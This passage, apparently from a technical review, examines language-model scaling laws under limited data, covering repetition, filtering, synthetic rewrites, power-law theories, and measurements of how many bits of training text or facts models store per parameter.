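This also means that four passes over the same data won't always do almost no harm. The model in that comparison had about five unique tokens per parameter, for which the simplest penalty is 0.014 nats or less. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens of specialist text with general web text and varied the number of passes over the specialist part. Their larger models had less than one unique token per parameter. On mathematical text, a model with 520 million parameters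 reached a loss about 0.5 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, and with half the training. Reusing the number of passes that suited a model with 80 million parameters would have made the larger model's loss 0.85 nats higher than necessary on medical papers and 2.49 nats higher on court decisions.

The two laws lead to opposite recommendations for using extra compute when text is limited. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using more of it for extra passes than for extra parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for one-pass training, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to Hoffmann's published points instead of their own runs. Refitting the constants to those 29 one-pass runs raised the variance explained in them from 71% to 99% and reversed the recommendation. Lovelace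 and colleagues also trained the models recommended under each law. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the model chosen using their law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 17.7 after 3 passes, compared with 19.3 for the model chosen using the effective-data law, which had 950 million parameters and was trained for 7 passes.

### Making memorisation harder

Developers can also discourage memorisation during training through regularisation. The usual method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. The stronger decay made models slightly worse when they saw each token only once, so it helps only when text is scarce.

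Xu and colleagues added masked-input regularisation, which trains the model to predict the next token both from each original sequence and from a copy with random tokens blanked out. The model can then rely less on the exact wording of the preceding text. With 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but lowered that of a 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. Strong weight decay had a much larger effect. For a 257-million-parameter model, tuning weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 before any masking.

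Hoffmann's formula, in which extra text helps every model equally, fitted these runs poorly. The benefit of unique text grew with model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had assumed. Xu and colleagues proposed a law they call SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Model size and unique data now share one bracket, so the scarcer of the two dominates the loss, and ρ controls how sharply the loss shifts from depending on one to depending on the other. The formula omits the number of passes because each loss in the fit comes from the best training settings found for that size and dataset. After being fitted to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Hoffmann's formula. By this law, masking had the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text.

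SoftQ also estimates the irreducible loss at 0.31 nats, while the other fits to web text give 1.8 or 1.9. Its fit uses 20 runs, all on 400 million tokens or fewer, which is too little evidence to treat 0.31 as a measurement of how predictable text is.

### Does better text make the curve steeper?

Web pages contain a lot of spam, menus and garbled text, and developers usually throw most of it away. If filtering only lowers the loss curve, its benefit in compute stays about the same at every scale, but if it makes the curve steeper, the benefit grows with scale. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the curve without changing its slope.

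Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, asked the same question about text. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite it. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Both the coefficients (A and B) and the exponents (α and β) changed with the dataset, often with opposing effects on the loss. A dataset that had passed only a first filter had B = 1,537 and β = 0.23. After further filtering and the removal of exact duplicates, B fell to 157, which lowers the loss, but β fell to 0.16, so each doubling of the data cut the data term by 10% instead of 15%. Because of these trade-offs, the curves cross, and the best dataset for small models may not be the best for large ones.

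The fitted exponents are uncertain despite the large number of runs. Across the filtered datasets, the coefficient A was correlated with its exponent α, and B with β (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.96). Real differences between datasets could cause this, but so could the fitting, because a change in the coefficient can offset a slightly wrong exponent. In one comparison of five datasets, estimates of the loss floor E ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 nats. A floor of 0.05 would mean that a perfect predictor typically gives the next token a probability of 95%, which is hard to believe. The crossing of the curves is better supported than any particular exponent, since other researchers have seen it directly.

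Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version for as many passes as were useful. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long they were trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more, when trained long enough, did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. The filtered datasets are smaller, so a long run has to repeat them more often, and past some point new text of poor quality helps more than another pass over good text.

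When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled into random order, small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters got slightly better in most cases. They estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to give better results than training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 26,000 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, so filtering makes sense for now.

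### Redundant text

A dataset can be redundant without containing exact copies. In *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues grouped similar documents into clusters and measured how densely the documents were packed. They trained over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters. On dense datasets, where many documents resemble each other, loss improved more slowly and was higher than the curve fitted to earlier training predicted. This is a real shortfall from the scaling law, and redundancy is a plausible cause, because the thousandth account of the same football match adds little to the first ten.

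The paper's theory is less convincing than its observation. The theory implies that the total information in a dense dataset shrinks as samples are added, which would make performance fall. Explaining the slowdown requires only that each new sample add less information than the last. The paper also attributes some of the slowdown to training small models on very many tokens, an effect the ordinary formula already predicts.

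Evidence on removing duplicates is mixed. Ardalani and colleagues found that removing exact copies left 83% of the text but cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100, and removing near copies cut it by a factor of 300. Both factors come from extrapolated curves with the doubtful values of E, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Muennighoff and colleagues removed every document that shared 100 characters with another, repeated what was left four times, and saw no improvement on their language tasks.

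### Rewritten text as a substitute

Developers can also have an existing model rewrite web pages, which puts old content in new words. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one such dataset, the 486-billion-token FinePhrase. It is unclear how much of this text counts as new. *BeyondWeb* (2025) points out that rephrasing inherently repeats content in a way that ordinary scaling laws don't measure.

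Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, compared repeating text with adding generated rewrites of it, using 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters. Repeating the text with well-tuned settings gave a loss of 3.55 on held-out web pages. Adding up to 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, which they estimate is as much as training on 1.48 times as much real text would have done. Further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next worked better, raising the estimate to 1.80 times.

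The rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of its knowledge may have leaked into them. Kim and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole gain. Training a generator on the same limited text would have settled the question, but they did not do this.

At larger scale, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, but when the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Generated textbooks alone were notably worse than web text. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text, which is some evidence against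 the idea that rewrites help mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge. Rewriting can therefore make a limited supply of real text more useful, but these results don't show that rewritten text can replace real text.

### How much progress came from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contributions of better text and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. Loss on held-out text would have favored models trained on similar text, so they compared the models on ten benchmarks instead.

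At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data had raised compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and improvements in models by a factor of 3.7. A developer using the 2019 text would have needed 12 times the compute to match the score that the 2025 text gave. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variance in scores.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion tokens, so most of the gain at this scale must come from better text rather than more text.

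For the same reason, the result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han caution that small models have little capacity and benefit most from careful selection, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower quality, as the filtering experiments suggest. They add that much of the work on models went into making very large training runs possible, which a small run can't measure. The benchmarks are relatively easy and mostly multiple-choice, and the scores are noisier than loss. Some newer collections also used classifiers to pick text expected to improve performance, so part of the gain may come from text that suits such tests. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can sustain the improvement once developers have selected the best of the public web.

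### Repetition and memorisation

A model that overfits on repeated text is memorising in the plain sense that it gets better at passages it has seen and worse at ones it hasn't. Strong weight decay and masking make memorisation harder, and both lowered the loss on new text. If models predicted new text mainly by drawing on stored passages, these methods should have raised that loss. Masking helped most where an ordinary word or punctuation mark followed an unfamiliar context, such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts. But while the masked model was better by at least one nat on 6.6% of tokens, it was worse by at least that much on 5.4%.

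This is evidence against the idea that a model is a store of passages, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it is a store of facts. A fact that appears on many pages in different words can survive weight decay, masking and rewriting. New text contains more examples of old patterns, but it also contains new names and events, and learning either lowers the loss on held-out pages. We therefore can't use the advantage of 400 billion new tokens over four passes through 100 billion to work out how much of the learning was storage.

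Training text that shares little with the test is more informative. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their English text with Python code and saw no overall decline on English tasks. Scores on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, jumped as soon as they added any code. Python files are unlikely to contain the answers, so the models had probably learned something more general, perhaps how to keep track of things that change over a long passage. The shuffled documents, by contrast, have no grammar or argument, but "France" and "Paris" still appear together in them, and Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit from such associations. To measure general skills and learned associations separately, researchers would have to control which facts appear in the training text and how often.

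## Theories of the power law, and why its shape does not show what was learned

Training sweeps show that loss falls as a power law, but not why. Theorists have worked out the curves of theoretical learners simple enough to analyse completely, and a learner that only memorises follows the same power-law curve as one that acquires general skills. The curve alone is therefore not evidence of understanding, as it would be if only a model that generalises could produce it.

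### A learner that only memorises

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a lookup table that receives items at random from an infinite list. Each item has a fixed label, and the table stores every item it receives along with its label. When an item comes up again, the table returns the stored label. When an item is new, the table has no answer, which counts as an error. The error rate is therefore the probability that the next item is new.

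If item k comes up with probability p_k, the chance that it is still missing after D examples is (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error is

error(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D.

How fast this falls depends on the frequencies. Hutter assumed a Zipf law, in which p_k is proportional to k^−(1+α), so a few items are very common and a long tail of items is rare. Word counts in English roughly follow such a law with α near zero. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. (This α describes frequencies and is not the size exponent in the loss formula.)

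After D examples, the table has almost certainly stored every item with a probability well above 1/D, and it lacks almost every item with a probability well below that. The boundary is the item with a probability of about 1/D. Under the Zipf law, its position in the list is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). All the items beyond position n have a combined probability proportional to n^−α. Putting the boundary in place of n gives

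error ∝ D^(−α/(1+α)).

The lookup table can have any exponent between 0 and 1, and a long tail is enough to make its exponent as small as those measured in the early sweeps. With α = 0.1, the exponent is 0.091, and the table would still fail on 34% of items after a million examples and on 10% after a trillion.

Hutter also tried labels that vary at random. The loss then levels off at a floor set by the randomness, like E in the loss formula, and the loss in excess of that floor falls with the same exponent as before. He calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but it shows that a learner that cannot generalise can still produce a power law, a small exponent and an irreducible loss.

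### A learner that acquires skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the opposite assumption, that a model has to learn procedures such as addition. They suppose that prediction breaks down into many separate abilities, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that how often each is needed to predict text follows a Zipf law.

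Suppose a model needs τ training examples that use a skill before it learns the skill. Skill k appears in about D·p_k of the D examples, so the model learns the skills down to position n in the list, where D·p_n = τ and n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). The remaining error comes from cases that need skills further down the list, and their combined probability is again proportional to n^−α. The error therefore falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as for the lookup table.

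Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that real networks can behave this way. It had 500 subtasks, with frequencies following a Zipf law with α = 0.4. Each input named a subtask and gave 100 random bits, and the answer was whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A string of 100 random bits practically never recurs, so a network could not succeed by recalling earlier inputs. It had to find out which three bits mattered. Small networks trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples learned most subtasks abruptly, the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. (Michaud and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain sudden gains in what large models can do.)

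The exponents did not match the theory exactly. The exponent for loss against training steps was about 0.45, compared with 0.29 in the theory, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model usually underestimates this exponent.

### The two learners side by side

Suppose α = 1 and item k has probability 1/(k(k+1)), so the first three items have probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. All items after item n have a combined probability of exactly 1/(n+1). For these frequencies, Hutter's formula gives the table an error of about 0.886/√D. If the other learner needs ten examples of each skill and sees 10,000 examples in total, skill 31 appears about ten times and skill 32 slightly less often, so it learns 31 skills and fails on 1/32 of cases.

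| Training examples | Items stored by the table | Table's error | Skills learned | Skill learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 8.9% | 2 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 176 | 0.89% | 31 | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,770 | 0.089% | 315 | 0.32% |

For both learners, a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about ten. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results are two parallel lines with a slope of −1/2. The gap between the lines comes only from the assumption of ten examples per skill. A researcher who fits a curve to a real model doesn't know how many examples it needs or what the items are, and so can't identify the learner from the height of the line either.

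The curves agree because the mathematics is nearly the same. Hutter's derivation does not require each item to be a single fact. He notes that his analysis would nearly apply if similar inputs could be sorted into fixed groups in advance and the learner treated everything in a group alike. A table entry would then cover inputs the learner had never seen, which is generalisation. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include a module that "retrieves a fact", so a model made entirely of stored facts would fit their theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) places Hutter's model and theirs in the same regime of a wider theory, with the same exponent for data.

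The quantization model also predicts how the two exponents are related. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α itself, and the data exponent should equal the size exponent divided by one plus the size exponent. Hoffmann's reported size exponent of 0.34 gives a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the reported 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues removes most of this support, because its size exponent of 0.348 gives 0.26 but its data exponent is 0.366. Michaud and colleagues themselves judged the published exponents too messy to support or contradict the theory. Even a perfect match would not have shown whether the quanta were facts or skills.

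### What the shape depends on instead

If only the data change, so that all m items are equally common, the lookup table's error falls roughly as e^(−D/m), which is an exponential rather than a power law. From results like this, Novikov (2026) concludes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often the learner meets each situation and does not reveal the learner's internal structure. He traces power laws of practice back to aircraft factories in the 1930s, where the labour needed per aircraft fell by a fixed fraction with each doubling of total output.

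Novikov's own model also yields a power law when all situations are equally common, provided the chance of mastering a new one shrinks in the right way as the learner improves. So the curve is not a reliable guide to the environment either. The model shows that a power law can arise in many ways, but it cannot represent generalisation or the transfer of skills, so the comparison between memorising and generalising rests on the work of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues.

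Some theories explain the power law without assuming a Zipf law. A language model's last step, the softmax, turns its internal scores into probabilities. According to *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), this step alone can make loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time when the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few outcomes. In the paper's simplified model, adding power laws to the data left the exponent at one third. Without the softmax, the loss followed a power law only if the data did. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) accepts that the exponent depends on the data early in training, while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

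A different mechanism may explain the returns to model size. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied models that pack many more features into this list than they have room to keep separate. The features then interfere with one another, and in a toy model this made the loss inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of openly available language models fitted the same pattern. The argument is about how densely a model packs its features, so it applies equally well whether those features represent names or rules.

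### An exponent predicted from the text

These theories all explain why a power law could appear, but they don't predict the exponent for a particular body of text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from two measurable properties.

The first property is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. In a story, the word "dog" makes "bark" more likely over the next few words, but less so further on. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart and found that it falls roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the data exponent in the loss formula.) In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance, or horizon, proportional to D^(1/(2β)).

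The other property is how much a longer context helps. As a perfect predictor receives more preceding tokens, its remaining uncertainty approaches a floor, and the gap to that floor shrinks as n^−γ. If a model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its reducible loss is the gap at the horizon. Substituting the horizon for n gives a data exponent of

α_D = γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues applied this to TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by OpenAI's models, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

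| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fall in reducible loss when data doubles | 12% | 9% |
| Growth in horizon when data grows tenfold | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |

To test the prediction, they trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The exponents they measured agreed with the predicted ones within the uncertainty, both in fits to all eight WikiText results and in fits to up to ten of the twelve TinyStories results. They also measured the loss separately for each context length. The loss curves looked quite different, but after rescaling with the measured β and γ they fell almost onto a single curve.

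The prediction is not fully independent of training. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. But they used how loss falls with context length, not with data, and several different kinds of model gave consistent values. A bigger limitation is that the horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

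This result is slightly better evidence about learning than the shape of a curve alone. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so a program that counts exact strings soon has too few examples of each. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such programs to fall short of the predicted exponent, because they can't make good use of everything within the horizon. The transformers did reach that exponent, which is some evidence that they do more than store exact strings. They could still be storing looser associations, such as between "dog" and "bark".

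The theory also differs from the simpler models on where the exponent comes from. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* used artificial grammars, in which small units combine into larger ones. When the task was to classify sequences, a Zipf law in the grammar controlled the exponent, as in Hutter's model. When the task was to predict the next token, the exponent depended only on the hierarchy. If natural language works the same way, researchers can't infer from a model's exponent how common its facts or skills are.

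### Single tokens learned in steps

The subtasks in Michaud's experiment were artificial. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary training text, which included books, web pages, mathematics and code in English and Chinese. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual held-out tokens, each in its own context, throughout the run. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starting points.

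Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss to estimate when it dropped (the learning time), by how much and how steeply. They could still reproduce the slope of the overall loss curve after giving every token the same average drop and keeping only the differences in timing. The loss drops early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and the distribution of learning times roughly follows a power law. The pattern also held across 50 runs with 1 to 35 billion training tokens and 60 runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

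An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so the method can miss slower progress before or after it. Michaud and colleagues had compared the losses of seven models of different sizes, from EleutherAI's Pythia series, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell in a single abrupt drop, but on most it improved at several sizes, so it is uncertain whether models learn everything in steps. The timing result is better supported, since Wang and colleagues could use it to speed up training. They gave more weight to documents with many tokens whose loss was due to drop in the next stretch of training, and the held-out loss fell 11% faster.

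In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations, using numbers that wrap around at 23. All ten lengths were equally common. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the average loss fell in nearly a straight line, with no clear power law. So the loss of a network learning arithmetic can fall without following a power law, just as a lookup table's does when all its items are equally common.

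Even the curve of a single token does not show what the model learned, because a sudden drop could mean that the model has stored a name or worked out a rule. Wang and colleagues averaged the drops for seven kinds of text, including code, mathematics and general web pages, and after alignment the averages had almost exactly the same shape.

### Measurements that could separate the readings

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to know which tokens improved and what the improvement depends on. In the toy models, the difference is visible in individual items. The lookup table has a 63% chance of having stored an item expected to occur once in the training data, and a 1% chance of having stored one expected to occur 0.01 times. A learner with the right skill gets both items right. The equivalent measurement for a language model would be its loss on held-out tokens, such as the digits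 of sums, sorted by how often the same answer followed a similar context in the training text.

The average loss can hide such differences because tokens do not contribute to it equally. In the Pythia models, losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits dominated the average. A model that raises its probability for the last word of a deduction from 50% to 99% lowers its loss on that word by only about one bit. A model could therefore become much better at deduction with little effect on its average loss, so it would help if developers published the loss on words that complete a deduction separately.

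Loss for each kind of text is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that their model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages earliest, then mathematics and factual material, then question-answering, reasoning and code. Loss also dropped later on rare tokens and on tokens that need a long context. Code may come last for either of these reasons, so the order doesn't necessarily show that storage comes before reasoning. A fairer comparison would match tokens for frequency and context length, and vary only whether a rule determines the answer.

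Researchers can also measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when they change a model's parameters slightly. Earlier work had linked memorised examples to directions of high curvature and generalisation to flatter ones. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that curvature separates the two in both language and image models. It places fact recall and arithmetic on a continuum between reciting long passages and reasoning from scratch. Arithmetic is the standard example of a rule that replaces a list of memorised answers, so its place in the middle suggests that a language model may use both the rule and memorised answers to do a sum.

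## Controlled experiments that separate stored facts from skills

Researchers can measure stored facts and skills separately by generating the training text themselves. If they draw every token at random, a model can only store the text. If every example follows a rule, they can test the model on new examples.

### Memorisation as bits saved

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many bits of its training text a model stores. Researchers had usually counted a passage as memorised if they could get a model to produce it. Morris and colleagues object that a model can be made to produce almost any string, and that it may calculate a right answer, such as the value of 2^100, without having memorised it.

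They use compression instead. If a trained model gives a passage x the probability q(x), arithmetic coding can store the passage in −log₂ q(x) bits. Some of the saving comes from general patterns that any good model would know, so they subtract whatever a reference model already explains. If the reference model gives the passage the probability p(x), then

memorisation of x = log₂ max{q(x), p(x)} − log₂ p(x).

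This is the number of extra bits someone who already has the reference model can save by also having the trained one. It is zero when the reference model predicts the passage at least as well as the trained model does. Everything the reference model explains counts as generalisation. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text to predict | Trained model | Reference model | Memorisation |
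|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| "Paris", as the capital of France | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| The last three digits of a private phone number | 1/2 | 1/1024 | 9 bits |

Morris and colleagues first trained models on random text, which has no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without memorisation, the best possible prediction gives every token a probability of 1/2048. That amounts to 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per sequence, so a model can only encode a sequence in fewer bits if it has stored some of it. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and were trained for a million steps on sets of different sizes. They stored small sets completely, but on larger sets the total number of stored bits reached a ceiling that adding sequences did not raise. This ceiling, the model's capacity, was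 about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 complete sequences.

These runs used 16-bit parameters. Switching to 32-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. All these capacity figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to pack the data.

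### Memorisation and double descent on real text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. Nobody knows the true probabilities of web text, so they used two other models as references. One was the same size as the model being studied but trained on the whole dataset. The other was the model with the lowest loss on the test text, which could be much larger. Measured against the second reference, memorisation rose as they added passages until it approached the studied model's capacity, then declined as they added more.

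The loss on held-out text changed direction at about the same point, rising as the training set approached the model's capacity and falling quickly once the set exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern double descent because error falls, rises around the point where a model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. By a rough calculation, if the reference needs 4 bits per token, a passage contains 256 bits, and the model with 6.86 million parameters is full after about 98,000 passages. Morris and colleagues saw held-out loss start to improve at around 100,000.

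"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" suggests that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. The compression argument predicts the same thing. But passages also share names and facts, and storing those once saves space too. The measured decline in memorisation also depends partly on how memorisation is defined. Once the small model stops overfitting, the larger reference model predicts most passages better than it does, and those passages are then counted as having zero memorisation. The small model no longer holds the individual passages, but the measurement doesn't show what it stores instead.

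Two further tests support the claim that the average passage leaves little trace. When the training set was small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, the share they could complete fell to almost exactly that for passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues also tried to tell from a passage's loss whether a model had trained on it, and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million passages and 0.55 after training on 171 million. The curve they fitted to smaller models had predicted 0.95 and 0.55.

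Storage was very uneven, though. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could store, memorised the passages with the rarest words. Seventeen of the twenty passages it memorised most contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and it could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

### Fifteen trillion tokens in 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token.

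To reproduce a passage exactly, a model has to store whatever the general patterns of language leave uncertain. This is about 2.6 bits per token, based on the refitted irreducible loss of 1.82 nats from the Chinchilla sweep. Exact copies of all 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 39 trillion bits, nearly 1,400 times the model's capacity, so it could hold exact copies of at most about 11 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the text. Even if the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter were far too low and the model could fill all 16 bits of every parameter, it could hold only 0.3%.

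So the model can't be storing most of its training text word for word. Chiang already allowed for this in his comparison with a JPEG. The average is also a poor guide to text that occurs many times. Suppose a software licence of 1,000 tokens appears on 100,000 pages. The model needs only about 2,600 bits to store it once, which is 0.00003 bits for each of the 100 million training tokens it accounts for. That is far below the average, yet the stored copy lowers the loss on all 100,000 pages. The same holds for a fact that appears on many pages in different words. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, which made their measurements cleaner but excluded much of this kind of storage.

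The choice of reference matters even more. In the runs on real text, the reference is a model trained on more text, which has learned common facts. A model can name Paris as the capital of France only by recalling it, since no rule yields the answer, yet the measure counts this as generalisation. The measure separates information peculiar to the training sample from information that holds across the whole body of text, so a model full of common facts and a model full of useful procedures could both score close to zero on memorisation. Like the experiments with repeated data, this one is therefore strong evidence that models do more than store passages, but it gives little evidence that they do more than store facts.

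### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts directly. They invented between 10,000 and 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These facts, not counting the name, amount to 47.6 bits per person. They wrote these facts into short biographies and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, usually in different wording.

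Allen-Zhu and Li then added up the loss on only the tokens that state a name or a fact, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance". A model that has stored nothing about a person needs 47.6 bits to encode the six facts, and one that has stored them all needs none, so the reduction from 47.6 bits measures how much a model has stored about that person. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure dropped to 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

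The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has several likely causes. On random sequences, every token counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies must also use some parameters to write English and to find the right fact for a name, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not count this towards its capacity. Training length differed too. In a million steps of 2,048 sequences, a model trained on 36,000 sequences processes each one about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biographical fact. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower figure from losses and used quantisation, which means rounding parameters to fewer bits, as a separate check. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe the figure as an estimate made through quantisation. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced the models' capacity, while rounding to 4 bits more than halved it.

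*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one, but the two measure different things. Other set-ups give other values. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) got 0.785 bits per parameter when they trained small transformers to learn randomly assigned answers to pairs of numbers.

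| Experiment | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter | 2.0 or more |
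| Song and Ye | Random answers to pairs of numbers | 0.8 |

These numbers therefore give forecasters only rough limits. How much a model stores also depends on the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text, the models stored only a twentieth as much about people whose facts came up 100 times as they did without the junk. When every useful passage began with a special token, the models stored half as much. In real training text, a website's name might have the same effect as the token.

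A model can store facts without being able to use them. A model trained on varied biographies of each person could answer new questions, such as when the person was born. Measured capacity was nearly as high with only one fixed text per person, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that a model trained this way could recite the text yet answer almost no questions about it.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that got every fact right. Its width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

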